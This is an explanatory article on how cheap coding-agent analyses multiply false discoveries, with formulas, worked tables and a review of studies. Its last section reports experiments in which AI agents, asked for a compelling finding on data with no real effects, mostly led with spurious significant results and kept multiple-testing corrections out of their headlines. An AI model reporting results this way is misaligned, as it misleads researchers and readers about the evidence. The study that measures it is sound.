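# How cheap automated iteration multiplies false discoveries in research

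## What a false discovery is and why the cost of an analysis matters

A false discovery is a false claim that researchers report as statistically significant. Every field that relies on statistical tests produces some, because random variation sometimes looks like a real effect. The number depends partly on how many analyses researchers try. Someone who analyses the same data in twenty ways and publishes the most striking result has had twenty chances to find a fluke. For most of the history of statistics, each analysis took hours or days of skilled work. Since 2025, researchers have been able to give that work to coding agents, which are AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that write and run analysis code by themselves. An additional analysis now costs between a few cents and a few dollars. Researchers disagree about how much harm this causes and how to remedy it.

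### One test, two error rates

An economist who wants to know whether a job-training programme raises employment might randomly assign applicants to the programme or to a comparison group, then count how many in each group have work a year later. The two groups will differ a little even if the programme has no effect. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is zero. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Most researchers call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or lower. Colquhoun (2014) calls this cut-off "entirely arbitrary" in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*.

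An economist who tests a useless programme once, with an analysis fixed in advance, has a 5% chance of a significant result. This 5% is the false positive rate, the probability that a false claim comes out as significant. The opposite mistake is to miss a programme that works. Power is the probability that one analysis detects a true claim, and researchers commonly choose sample sizes that give 80% power.

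The chance that a significant result is wrong depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of tested claims that are true. If economists test 200 training programmes of which 20 work, tests with 80% power will detect 16 of the 20. Of the 180 programmes that don't work, 5%, or 9, will pass the test anyway. So 9 of the 25 significant findings, or 36%, are false. This share is the false discovery rate. Colquhoun got 36% from the same proportions, and again from simulated experiments.

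The false positive rate is the 9 errors divided by the 180 useless programmes, and the false discovery rate is the same 9 errors divided by the 25 published findings. Researchers set the false positive rate when they choose a threshold, but the false discovery rate also depends on power and the base rate, so it can change even when the threshold stays at 5%.

| Programmes that work, out of 200 | Power | True findings | False findings | False discovery rate |
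|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 5 | 6% |
| 20 | 80% | 16 | 9 | 36% |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

According to Colquhoun, power of around 50% is common in published work, so the bottom row is not an extreme case. Lower base rates raise the share of false discoveries even more. Colquhoun compares this to a medical screening test that likewise detects 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If 1% of people have the condition, 86% of those who test positive are healthy.

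Nobody observes the base rate directly, and it is the weak point of any such calculation. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, called Colquhoun's 10% "wholly unrealistic" but admitted they had no better idea of the true value. The terminology is also confusing. Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, wrote that "false-positive rate" might have been the better label for the share of findings that are false, so readers have to check which total an author is dividing by.

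### Searching without meaning to

The arithmetic so far assumes one analysis per claim. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) lists flexibility in designs, definitions, outcomes and methods of analysis among the things that make a finding less likely to be true, along with small studies and low base rates. The training economist has this flexibility when deciding whether to count people who dropped out of the programme, whether ten hours a week is "employment", and whether to adjust the comparison for age or earlier earnings, and with what kind of model. Each combination of choices is a different analysis, and each run whose result the economist could have reported is an attempt. Specification search means trying different samples, outcomes, controls or models and choosing among them after seeing the results.

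Glaeser (2006), in *Researcher Incentives and Empirical Methods*, considers a researcher who has ten candidate variables, all unrelated to the outcome and to one another, and reports whichever fits best. The chance that at least one of them passes the 5% test is 40%. Spanos (2000), in *Revisiting data mining*, objects to using the same data both to arrive at a claim and as evidence for it. He compares this to a marksman who fires at a blank wall and then paints the bull's-eye around the hole. He does not object to every search, because a researcher who uses the data to check whether a model's assumptions hold, and changes the model when they fail, may end up with a more reliable result. He judges a search by how easily the whole procedure could have led the researcher to accept a false claim.

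Very little of this requires dishonesty. Quiggin (2003), in *Data mining*, pointed out that no one gets a specification right the first time. Ideally, economists would explore one data set and test the resulting hypothesis on another, but their data are scarce and expensive, so they explore and test on the same numbers. Johnston and DiNardo, in an econometrics textbook that Spanos quotes, write that these searches went largely unreported because colleagues considered them reprehensible and because it was practically impossible to calculate correct p-values for the final results.

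A researcher can select a result without looking for a favourable one. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, imagine a coding agent that examines the effect of a minimum-wage rise on teenagers and on adults, then concentrates on teenagers because their estimated response is larger. Either test would have been valid if someone had chosen it beforehand. When the choice depends on the data, the p-value no longer limits the risk of a false positive as it normally would, even if the agent accurately describes what it did. Glaeser similarly remarks that people who gather their own data can be biased subconsciously, so their belief that they acted honestly doesn't show that their results are unbiased.

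The attempts can also be spread across several people. Glaeser cites work by Denton from 1985 on ten statisticians who each correctly test a single variable, while journals publish only significant results. The published record is then the same as if one researcher had tested all ten variables and kept the best. Because each statistician followed the rules, a rule against dishonest analysis would not catch any of them.

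### When labour set the limit

The complaint predates the electronic computer. A VoxEU column traces it to 1940, when Milton Friedman, reviewing Jan Tinbergen's statistical models of the economy, objected that Tinbergen had picked equations because they gave high correlations. But searching and checking were both laborious then. Glaeser notes that in the 1950s, having students reproduce a famous empirical result would have been prohibitively costly.

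By 1983 the economist Michael Lovell thought this restraint was disappearing. Stepwise regression programs, which add and drop variables automatically according to how well they fit, had partially automated "the art of fishing over alternative models", as Spanos quotes him. High correlations and significant coefficients had become easier to find, but Lovell doubted that knowledge of how the economy works had grown in proportion. He also proposed a discount, which Glaeser restates. If a researcher has picked the best of ten candidate variables, a result that looks significant at 5% should count as significant only at 40%. For a true 5% level, the reader should require the result to look significant at roughly 0.5%.

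Glaeser extended Lovell's observation into a general argument about incentives. He wrote that economists assume everyone responds to rewards, yet treat researchers as "saintly automatons" when choosing statistical methods. He thought it more realistic to assume that researchers normally search for favourable results. He argued that because technology keeps making tests easier to run and more variables available, researchers' power to shape their results must be growing, and readers should become increasingly sceptical.

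Glaeser also saw that the same cheap computing could counteract bias, because it lets rivals check published findings. By 2006, students were reproducing famous results as routine exercises. He therefore left open whether the net effect was more bias or less. He thought checking works best where fresh, independent data exist. Another researcher can test a finding about American wages on British wages, but a comparison of income across all the world's countries leaves no other countries to test it on. He also argued that the best amount of data mining is more than zero, because writing up every failed test would use up time that researchers could spend on more informative work.

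When Glaeser wrote, there was already some support for the idea that a search can be disciplined. In *Data Mining Reconsidered*, Hoover and Perez used a data set and nine models analogous to those in Lovell's study to simulate a search by a fixed algorithm, which starts from a broad model and prunes it. They found pitfalls but judged the method broadly effective, at least for stable data with fairly simple dynamics. Their algorithm is much more orderly than a search in which a person or coding agent tries whatever seems sensible next.

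### What an attempt costs now

Stepwise regression automated only the choice of variables, while a coding agent does nearly all of the work. In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, Pepinsky (2026) describes a political scientist asking Claude Code about education and political participation in a data set. Claude Code loads and cleans the data, runs the regressions, draws the graphs and saves publication-ready tables. If the user doesn't specify a statistical model, it guesses one, and Pepinsky reports that the guess is usually correct.

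*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) gives the most detailed prices. Gao and Xiao had teams of agents assess ten published papers. For each paper, the agents reproduced the original result, listed other defensible ways of doing the analysis, discarded the invalid ones, ran many of the rest and checked one another's code. At list prices the ten assessments cost $553, between $28 and $96 each with a median of $56, and the median assessment took 3.2 hours of agent time. Together they produced 1,755 estimates, at about 32 cents each including the checking. Gao and Xiao built the system to expose fragile results, and they count every valid estimate, but someone who wanted only the most flattering estimate could use it just as well.

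In an earlier stage of their project, Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents six hypotheses about trends in stock-market trading, following the design of a study in which 164 teams of finance researchers had tested six hypotheses on shared data. The median agent finished its first report in 53 minutes for $3.17. All three rounds, including revisions after review, cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The human study took 343 researchers a combined total of about 27 years of work. The comparison is rough because the agents tried a narrower range of methods than the human teams, and the dollar figures cover only the use of the AI models, not the market data, the computers or the two researchers' time. Even so, no plausible adjustment for these differences would close the gap.

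In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that the central danger is the loss of a limit that human time and expertise used to place on the number of plausible analyses. As the effort needed for another analysis approaches zero, an agent can keep going until something looks publishable. They gave two agents the same American health survey and told both to make only defensible choices. The agent told to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed produced a small association with a p-value of 0.0006. The agent told to find nothing produced an estimate close to zero and a p-value of 0.855. This is a single pair of runs under openly slanted instructions, so it shows that such steering is possible but not how common it is. Running more analyses of the same people also adds no new observations that could settle which analysis is right.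 Agents can produce false findings even when the instructions don't name a conclusion. Gunsilius and colleagues asked agents only for a compelling finding, and the agents returned significant results 54% to 98% of the time on simulated data with no effects in them.

The number of researchers who work this way is less certain than the prices. Gunsilius and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, used coding agents more than once a week. Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers surveyed 1,260 people for it in February and March 2026. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it recruited respondents for a study that offered access to paid Claude accounts, which probably attracted people already curious about AI. But the count left out anyone who used agents only through general-purpose desktop applications,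 and it is nine months old in a fast-moving market. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that among active users of ChatGPT and Codex at organisations outside OpenAI, the share using Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to around 17% by June 2026. That figure covers organisations of every sort and cannot stand in for universities, but the share of researchers using agents has probably risen since the spring.

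Just over a quarter of the doctoral students and postdocs in the survey used agents every week, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. Users had posted about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but had not submitted more papers to journals. Lyttelton and colleagues warn that early adopters may have been more productive before they started using agents.

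Proposals for dealing with easily repeated analyses start from different views of the danger. Some researchers think the harm is limited, and they can cite *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), in which repeated runs of Claude Code and Codex on a question about immigration gave results broadly in line with those of 73 human teams. One proposal is to cap the number of attempts for each claim or project with an iteration budget, which would restore the limit that labour once imposed. Another is to charge researchers for each further attempt without limiting the number. Statistical correction lets the search run and adjusts the p-value afterwards. Gunsilius and colleagues do this by rerunning the agent on parts of the data to see how far its choice of analysis depended on a favourable result. Auditing would require researchers to declare, before they see any results, every analysis that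 counts as a reasonable test of the claim, and then open the entire search to inspection.

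## How the number of attempts sets the false discovery rate

How much any of these proposals can achieve depends on how quickly false findings accumulate as researchers make more attempts. *Critical Values Robust to P-Hacking* (McCloskey and Michaillat, 2026) models this. P-hacking means trying analyses or samples until a p-value falls below the threshold. The researcher in the model gains more from a significant result than from an insignificant one, and so stops only when an attempt succeeds or when time, money or stamina runs out.

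### Searching until something runs out

Let a be the significance level, normally 5%, and let g be the chance that the researcher manages to complete another attempt before having to stop. Suppose the claim is false and the researcher has just completed a first attempt. It is significant with probability a, and the search ends there. Otherwise the researcher starts another attempt and completes it with probability g, which puts them back where they were, with the same chances ahead. So if F is the probability that the search ends in a significant result,

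F = a + (1 − a) × g × F

and solving for F gives

F = a / (1 − g(1 − a)).

This is the false positive rate among researchers who complete at least one attempt. Those who complete none have nothing to report.

If no attempt succeeded, a researcher would complete 1/(1 − g) attempts on average, which is easier to picture than g itself. The table uses a 5% significance level, and its last column gives the stricter level needed to bring the false positive rate back to 5%.

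| g | Attempts the researcher could afford, on average | False positive rate | Level needed for a true 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 21% | 1.04% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% | 0.52% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 84% | 0.053% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 98% | 0.0053% |

The false positive rate in the model equals 5% multiplied by the average number of attempts that researchers actually make, so reaching the 84% in the fourth row takes only about 17 attempts on average. Even a researcher with no limit on attempts would need an average of 20 to get a false positive. When the claim is true and the test has 80% power, researchers make fewer than 1.25 attempts on average, because the first one usually works. A long search therefore suggests that the claim is false or that the test has little power.

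McCloskey and Michaillat put g at about 0.8, based on how often medical researchers abandon a study before it produces a result. Of 4,563 approved studies with a known outcome, 14% never started, and the share rises to about 24% with those that stopped early. Social-science studies gave a similar range. But those studies needed patients, staff and fieldwork, and a coding agent working on an existing data set needs none of them. At the 32 cents per estimate that Gao and Xiao paid, 100 attempts cost $32 and 1,000 cost $320. Nobody has measured g for researchers who use agents, so 0.99 and 0.999 are illustrations, though not extreme ones at those prices.

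One extension of the model adds a price for each attempt. A small price doesn't change the researcher's behavior, because the researcher continues as long as the price is lower than the chance of success multiplied by the extra reward for a significant result. With a 5% chance of success and a price of 32 cents, continuing is worthwhile if a significant result is worth about $6.50 more than an insignificant one. The difference is worth far more than that to anyone whose career depends on publications.

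The last column of the table comes from setting F to the desired level a and solving for the stricter level, here called c, that researchers would have to use:

c = a(1 − g) / (1 − ag).

At g = 0.8, the stricter significance level is about one fifth of a, so an estimate would have to lie about 2.6 standard errors from zero to be significant, compared with the usual 1.96. (A standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate.) The adjustment is a version of the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. McCloskey and Michaillat divide by the average number of attempts researchers make on a false claim under the stricter level. At g = 0.8, that average is 4.8, up from 4.2 under the original level, because researchers search for longer when the level is stricter.

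As g approaches 1, the corrected level tends to zero, so no fixed threshold is strict enough for an unlimited search. McCloskey and Michaillat had already concluded that thresholds should be stricter when technology makes p-hacking easier, and gave online surveys as an example. They also thought thresholds should be stricter for teams with more time, money or staff. The right threshold for a team with $30 to spend on coding-agent attempts is about ten times stricter than for a team with $3, but readers usually don't know which budget a team had.

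### When a budget sets the number

A constant chance of having to stop is a reasonable description of a busy person. An agent with a fixed allowance is simpler. If it can make N independent attempts at a false claim, each attempt fails with probability 1 − a, and all of them fail with probability (1 − a) multiplied by itself N times. The false positive rate is therefore

F = 1 − (1 − a)^N.

Ten attempts give the 40% that Glaeser calculated for ten unrelated variables. Twenty give 64%, and a hundred give 99.4%.

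*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) shows why the number of attempts allowed, rather than the researcher's patience, now limits the search, at least in experiments that use AI models in place of human participants. Running another version takes seconds and costs cents. The choices of prompt wording, model, settings, and rules for reading the answers combine into thousands of versions that researchers could defend. One example tests for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Depending on the version, the models showed strong human-like anchoring, none at all, or a strong effect in the opposite direction. With human participants, the cost of recruiting people for each new version would have ended the search early.

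A user can also increase N without intending to. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), which covered 140 valid runs of a modelling task, two agents considered more candidate models at a higher reasoning-effort setting. The agents reported these counts themselves, and an agent may drop a model for good reasons, so the counts measure attempts only roughly. But a user who raises the effort setting to get a more careful analysis may also get a wider search.

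Both formulas are special cases of a model in Pollanen's *The Certainty Bound* (2026). In it, a researcher has m available analyses and, after each failure, either publishes the null result, with probability q, or tries the next analysis. If the researcher never publishes a null result early, the false positive rate is that of a fixed budget, 1 − (1 − a)^m. If m has no limit, the rate is the one in McCloskey and Michaillat's model, with g equal to 1 − q.

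If researchers publish a null result after one in five failed analyses, their false positive rate cannot exceed 21%, however many analyses an agent could run. Cheap computing has its full effect on the rate only where researchers would never settle for a null result. Pollanen thinks most real fields are in an intermediate position, where researchers publish some null results and run a finite number of analyses.

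### One thousand claims

Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, the same proportion as among the 200 training programmes earlier. Each attempt again has 80% power and a 5% significance level, and the attempts at a claim are independent of one another. The researchers make up to N attempts at each claim and report it as a finding if any attempt is significant. For a base rate b and power w,

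false discovery rate = (1 − b)F / [(1 − b)F + bT]

where F is the false positive rate 1 − (1 − a)^N, and T is the chance of detecting a true claim at least once, 1 − (1 − w)^N.

| Attempts per claim | True findings | False findings | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 2 | 96 | 88 | 48% |
| 5 | 100 | 204 | 67% |
| 10 | 100 | 361 | 78% |
| 20 | 100 | 577 | 85% |
| 100 | 100 | 895 | 90% |

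Ioannidis derived the same formula for N teams that each test a claim once, a situation much like that of Denton's ten statisticians.

The second attempt finds 16 true claims that the first missed, but it also adds 43 false findings. The third to tenth attempts together add 273 false findings but only 4 true ones, because almost all the true claims have already been found.

The rate then levels off at 90%, which is one minus the base rate. By that point nearly every claim passes, true or false, so the findings contain about the same proportion of true claims as the set that was tested. Pollanen expresses this in odds. A significant result from a single attempt multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 16, because 80% is 16 times 5%. The multiplier falls to about 2.5 when the result comes from up to ten attempts. With a hundred attempts it is about 1.006, so the reader learns essentially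 nothing from the test.

Because of this ceiling, the harm from adding attempts depends on how many researchers were already making. If they had always tested each claim once, moving to a hundred attempts would raise the false discovery rate from 36% to 90%. But McCloskey and Michaillat's value of g = 0.8 implies that researchers were already making more than one. Applied to the same 1,000 claims, it gives about 95 true findings and 188 false ones, a false discovery rate of 66%. Going from there to 90% is a smaller increase in the rate, but it still means nearly five times as many false findings. The share of findings that are true falls from about one in three to one in ten.

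The false discovery rate can be high even if researchers make repeated attempts at only some claims. If they make a hundred attempts at one claim in ten, chosen without regard to whether it is true, and test the other nine once each, they report 130 false findings and 82 true ones, a false discovery rate of 61%.

### Testing more claims instead

An agent can also test more claims, once each. If researchers test 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 are true, they get 800 true findings and 450 false ones. That is ten times as many false findings as before, but the false discovery rate is still 36%. Anyone who has to read or check the literature has more work to do, but each finding is as likely to be true as before.

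That holds only if the additional claims are as plausible as the old ones. When a test took a week, researchers had a reason to pick claims they thought likely to be true. When it takes minutes, they can test every idea they have. Ioannidis noted that findings are less reliable in fields that test many relationships and do little to select them beforehand. In the extreme case, all 9,000 additional claims are false, and the base rate falls from 10% to 1%. One attempt at each claim then gives 80 true findings and 495 false ones, so 86% of the findings are false even if nobody searches for a favourable specification.

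The next table combines the two effects.

| Base rate | 1 attempt per claim | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 29% | 50% |
| 10% | 36% | 78% | 90% |
| 1% | 86% | 98% | 99% |

In a field where half the claims are true, a hundred attempts at each do less damage than a single attempt at each does in a field where 1% are true. Fields that test very unlikely claims therefore had a problem long before coding agents. Ioannidis's own example is a study of 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten truly affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power and one test each, the study would find six of the ten, along with some 5,000 false associations. If ten teams each repeated the exercise, the chance that a variant reported by at least one of them was genuine would fall from 12 in 10,000 to about 2.5 in 10,000. (Ioannidis printed 1.5, which doesn't match his formula.)

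Larger samples increase power but don't lower the 5% false positive rate, so they can reduce the false discovery rate only so far. Pollanen calculates that even with perfect power and a single attempt, at most 69% of findings are true when the base rate is 10%, and at most 17% when it is 1%.

A field's average false discovery rate can also hide large differences within the field. In another of Pollanen's examples, half of a field's claims have a base rate of 2% and the other half 18%. The field as a whole has a false discovery rate of 36%, the same as if the base rate were 10% throughout. But 75% of the findings from the weaker half are false, compared with 22% of those from the stronger half. If agents are used mostly to test unlikely hypotheses, the average for the whole literature will understate the false discovery rate among their findings.

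### Attempts that overlap

The calculations so far assume that attempts are independent, but those in a specification search rarely are. An economist who runs 100 regressions on one job-training data set, changing a control variable each time, uses the same people and mostly the same data. If chance put some unusually employable people in the training group, nearly all the regressions will make training look more effective than it is. The regressions therefore tend to produce false positives together or not at all. The effective number of attempts, meaning the number of independent attempts that would give the same chance of at least one false positive, is much smaller than 100.

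Geneticists have long needed an estimate of this number, because neighbouring gene variants tend to be inherited together and tests of them overlap. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* describes several formulas, all of which start from a table of the correlations between the k tests. One of the simplest is

effective number = 1 + (k − 1)(1 − V/k)

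where V is the variance of the table's eigenvalues. These are k numbers, adding up to k, that show how the variation in the results divides among independent directions. If the tests are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1, V is zero and all k tests count. If the tests are copies of one another, a single eigenvalue equals k and the rest are zero. V is then k, and the effective number is 1.

Published examples cover almost the whole range between those extremes:

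- In *Exome-wide association analysis reveals novel coding sequence variants associated with lipid traits*, four measures of fat in the blood count as 3.41 independent ones, so the overlap hardly matters.
- Nine psychological traits count as six in *Gene-Based Analysis of Regionally Enriched Cortical Genes in GWAS Data Sets*. To keep the overall false positive rate at 5%, each trait has to meet a level of 0.85%.
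- *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reports 2,304 trials of investment strategies on past data. A clustering method that groups similar trials reduced them to nine.

These estimates depend on the method used. Suppose every pair among 100 attempts has a correlation of 0.9. The eigenvalue formula gives an effective number of about 20, which implies a 64% chance of at least one false positive. If the test statistics follow a normal distribution, the actual chance is about 22%, the same as for five independent attempts. The false discovery rate in the example of 1,000 claims would then be about two thirds instead of 90%, but still nearly twice the rate for a single attempt.

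A correction that counts overlapping attempts in full can be strict enough to discard real effects. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* gives this as its reason for using an effective number of tests instead of the raw count.

When attempts overlap, the chance of at least one false positive is usually no higher than it would be if they were independent. McCloskey and Michaillat prove that their corrected threshold still works when the attempts are positively correlated, which they expect of most regressions that estimate similar quantities. Pollanen points out that dependence can also raise the chance of a false positive. For example, a researcher might be equally happy to report that training raises employment or that it lowers it, and test each possibility separately at the 5% level. The same fluke cannot pass both tests, so if training has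 no effect, the chance that one of them passes is 10%, slightly more than the 9.75% for two independent attempts.

The effective number of attempts also depends on what the agent varies. It rises little when the agent swaps one control variable for another, and more when the agent switches the outcome from employment to earnings or health, or looks only at women under 30, because these changes draw on different information or different people. The number of regressions in an agent's log is therefore a poor guide to how much the false discovery rate has risen, unless one also knows how different the regressions were.

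### How large the best null result looks

Searching inflates the reported effect as well as the chance that it passes the threshold. If a programme has no effect, estimates of its effect will average zero, with random errors in both directions, so keeping the highest of many estimates tends to select a large positive error. For independent attempts with normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is on average 1.5 standard errors above zero after 10 attempts, 2.5 after 100 and 3.2 after 1,000. If the standard error is two percentage points, a training programme with no effect will appear to raise employment by about 3 points after 10 attempts, 5 after 100 and 6.5 after 1,000.

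A test with 80% power can detect a real effect of about 2.8 standard errors. The largest of 100 null results is typically almost that big, and the largest of 1,000 is bigger, so a reader cannot tell a false finding from a real one by the estimate alone.

The strongest result expected from chance alone grows slowly, however, rising by only 0.7 standard errors when the number of attempts goes from 100 to 1,000. Quadrupling the sample doubles a real effect measured in standard errors, from 2.8 to 5.6, and does nothing for a null one. Large, precise studies can therefore still produce results that a search through null effects would be very unlikely to match. To recognize them, readers need to look at the strength of the evidence and not just at whether it passed the 5% threshold.

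Investment researchers make routine use of this calculation, because they can test a trading strategy on past prices as often as they like. They usually measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return divided by the variability of its returns. An approximation by Bailey and López de Prado gives the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

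expected best = s × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(eN))].

Here s is the standard error of the ratio, z(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had logged 545 trials when it evaluated the strategies it had chosen in advance on 139 days of data. The best of that many worthless strategies would be expected to reach a daily ratio of about 0.26, far above what any of the evaluated strategies achieved. Further exploration brought the total to 1,620 trials, which raised this hurdle from about 3.1 standard errors to 3.4.

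That calculation probably sets the hurdle too high, because it counts every logged trial as independent and many of them were not trading strategies. The best of nine independent null results is about 1.5 standard errors above zero, compared with about 3.5 for the best of 2,304. The strategy in *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* had a Sharpe ratio of 0.09, below even the lower hurdle, which worked out at 0.11.

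The calculation needs an accurate count of attempts, N. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) takes N from an automatic record of every distinct strategy that an AI search evaluated, rather than from an author's recollection. Without a count, a false discovery shows up only when new data arrive. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) describes one definition, under which a search is overfitted if the strategy that ranked best on the old data can be expected to rank below average on the new data.

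### What the conclusion depends on

The false positive rate rises under very few assumptions. Anyone who makes several attempts and reports any success will report more false claims than someone who makes one, unless the attempts are exact copies. This is true at any base rate, and the independence of the attempts affects only how quickly the false positive rate rises. The false discovery rate of 90% is far less robust, because it assumes a base rate of 10%, attempts that don't overlap much, and researchers who search this hard on nearly every claim.

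The effect of extra attempts on the false discovery rate depends mostly on the rule for reporting them. If the researchers published all ten of their attempts at each claim, a false claim would show a significant result in one attempt out of twenty on average, and a true claim in eight out of ten. With independent data for each attempt, a false claim would produce five or more successes out of ten only about six times in 100,000. Additional attempts would then make the literature more reliable. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) made this point in response to Ioannidis, whose calculation counts a claim as a finding if a single team succeeds. If the researchers in the running example had to succeed twice, on separate data, before reporting a claim, they would report 64 true findings and about 2 false ones, a false discovery rate of 3%.

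The second success has to come from new data, and it is often hard to get. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, only six held up consistently.

The model also reduces each result to "significant" or "not significant", so it treats a p-value of 0.0001 the same as one of 0.04, even though 0.0001 is much harder to reach by searching. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, objected that Ioannidis's model severely understates the evidence studies can provide, which partly builds his conclusion into the method. Ioannidis replied that his equations work with any significance level, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05.

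The formula for a fixed budget shows why both have a point. The false positive rate depends almost entirely on N multiplied by a, which is why Lovell's discount came to 0.5% for ten attempts. A hundred attempts at 0.5% produce a false positive about as often as ten at 5%. Strong evidence survives a search, but it has to be stronger when there are more attempts.

Real effects also vary in size, so claims don't divide simply into true and false. A training programme might raise employment by a tenth of a percentage point, which would be too little to justify the expense. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, replaced the two categories with a range of effect sizes and counted a claim as true if its effect exceeded a minimum worth caring about. Their simulated scientists repeated some failed experiments until they got a significant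 result, and published only the significant results.

In well-powered exploratory studies where about 9% of claims were true, 20% of published findings were true under the simple model, compared with 17% when effect sizes followed a single bell curve centred on zero. With the bell curve, many effects lie just below the minimum size that matters, and they often come out as significant in tests. These errors are milder than the ones in the simple model, since the effects do exist. But searching in the simulations also led to more exaggerated estimates and more estimates with the wrong sign, so it can also mislead readers who care only about the size of an effect.

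Finally, these formulas all assume that a single attempt has a 5% false positive rate. In observational research the rate may be much higher. If people who sign up for training are more motivated than those who don't, and the data contain no measure of motivation, comparing the two groups will show an effect even when the training is useless. A larger sample makes a false positive more likely, because it estimates the same misleading difference more precisely. Pollanen shows that with enough data the false positive rate approaches 100%, even with a single attempt. Limiting the number of attempts or correcting for it would not remove this bias.

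## What AI agents report when there is nothing to find

The formulas in the previous section describe a researcher who reports any attempt that succeeds. Only experiments can show whether coding agents do the same. The cleanest experiments use data in which the experimenters have set every effect to zero, so every significant result is a false positive.

### Simulated trials with no effects

In November 2026, Gunsilius and colleagues reported an experiment with 100 simulated datasets. Each describes an invented employment-support programme that has no effect on any of the outcomes measured. There are 2,000 participants at four sites, and a random half of the people at each site take part in the programme. The data cover nine outcomes, including employment, earnings, debt, psychological distress and self-rated health, each recorded six and twelve months after the programme. A codebook specifies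 the type of regression and how to compute the standard errors, but the AI agent chooses the outcome, the follow-up date, which participants to include and the control variables.

An honest supervisor might give a research assistant the same instructions that the agent receives in the prompt. According to the prompt, the team needs "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study", and the agent may explore the data as it sees fit. The prompt contains no request for a significant result, and the agent has to explain its choice, describe the alternatives it considered and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding.

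OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna led with a significant result in 97 of 99 usable reports. GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger model from the same company, did so in 88 of 100. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 74 of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 52 of 97. If agents led with significant results at these rates when testing the 900 false claims in the running example, they would report between 486 and 882 of them as findings, compared with 45 when researchers test each claim once.

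The tests were sound. Each agent had to save its chosen analysis as a program that would run on other data. In a companion experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues ran such programs on fresh datasets with no effects, and 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, about what a valid test should give. The excess significant results came from the agents' choice of which analysis to report.

The agents also stated how many tests they had run. The table's third column gives the median number stated in reports that led with a significant result. The fourth column gives the number of independent attempts that corresponds to each false positive rate under the fixed-budget formula.

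| Agent | Reports leading with a significant result | Tests stated (median) | Independent attempts that would give this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | about 76 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | about 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | about 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | about 15 |

The number of false positives that reach the reader depends on which result the agent leads with, as well as on how many tests it runs. Opus stated the most tests, four times as many as Luna, but had little more than half as many false positives. Its tests may have overlapped more. But nine outcomes at two dates give 18 possible tests before the agent looks at any subgroup, so a search of several hundred would almost always turn up at least one p-value below 0.05. In the 45 reports where Opus led with an insignificant result, it had probably seen significant ones and chosen not to lead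 with them.

The agents did much better when the programme had a real effect. In another version of the trial, the programme raised employment after a year by 6.2 percentage points, which also affected hours, earnings and enrolment in training. Luna reported a significant result in all 99 usable runs, and in 87 of them it chose an outcome that the programme had changed. When the effect on employment was 9.6 points, it did so in 98 of 99 runs. Luna will therefore usually find a sizeable effect if there is one, but a significant finding from Luna is very weak evidence that a programme works, because Luna reports one almost every time even when the programme has no effect.

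### Corrections that stay out of the headline

Without being asked, many of the agents adjusted p-values for the number of tests they had run, using standard methods such as the Bonferroni correction. Sol and Sonnet did so for all their significant lead findings, Opus for 96% and Luna for 58%. However, none returned the corrected p-value as the result of the chosen analysis. The corrected value appeared in the opening of the written report for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the agent.

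The openings also differed in how often they warned the reader. The first 800 characters included a statement that the finding failed a correction or was consistent with chance in 65% of Sonnet's significant reports, 54% of Opus's, 18% of Sol's and 1% of Luna's. If we count only false findings whose opening gives no concrete reason for doubt (calling a result "exploratory" doesn't count as one), the rates fall to about 19% of all reports for Opus, 23% for Sonnet, 62% for Sol and 83% for Luna. These rates are still well above 5%, but the gap between the two companies' models becomes much larger. Anyone who collects p-values from hundreds of reports by machine would miss these warnings, because they are in the prose.

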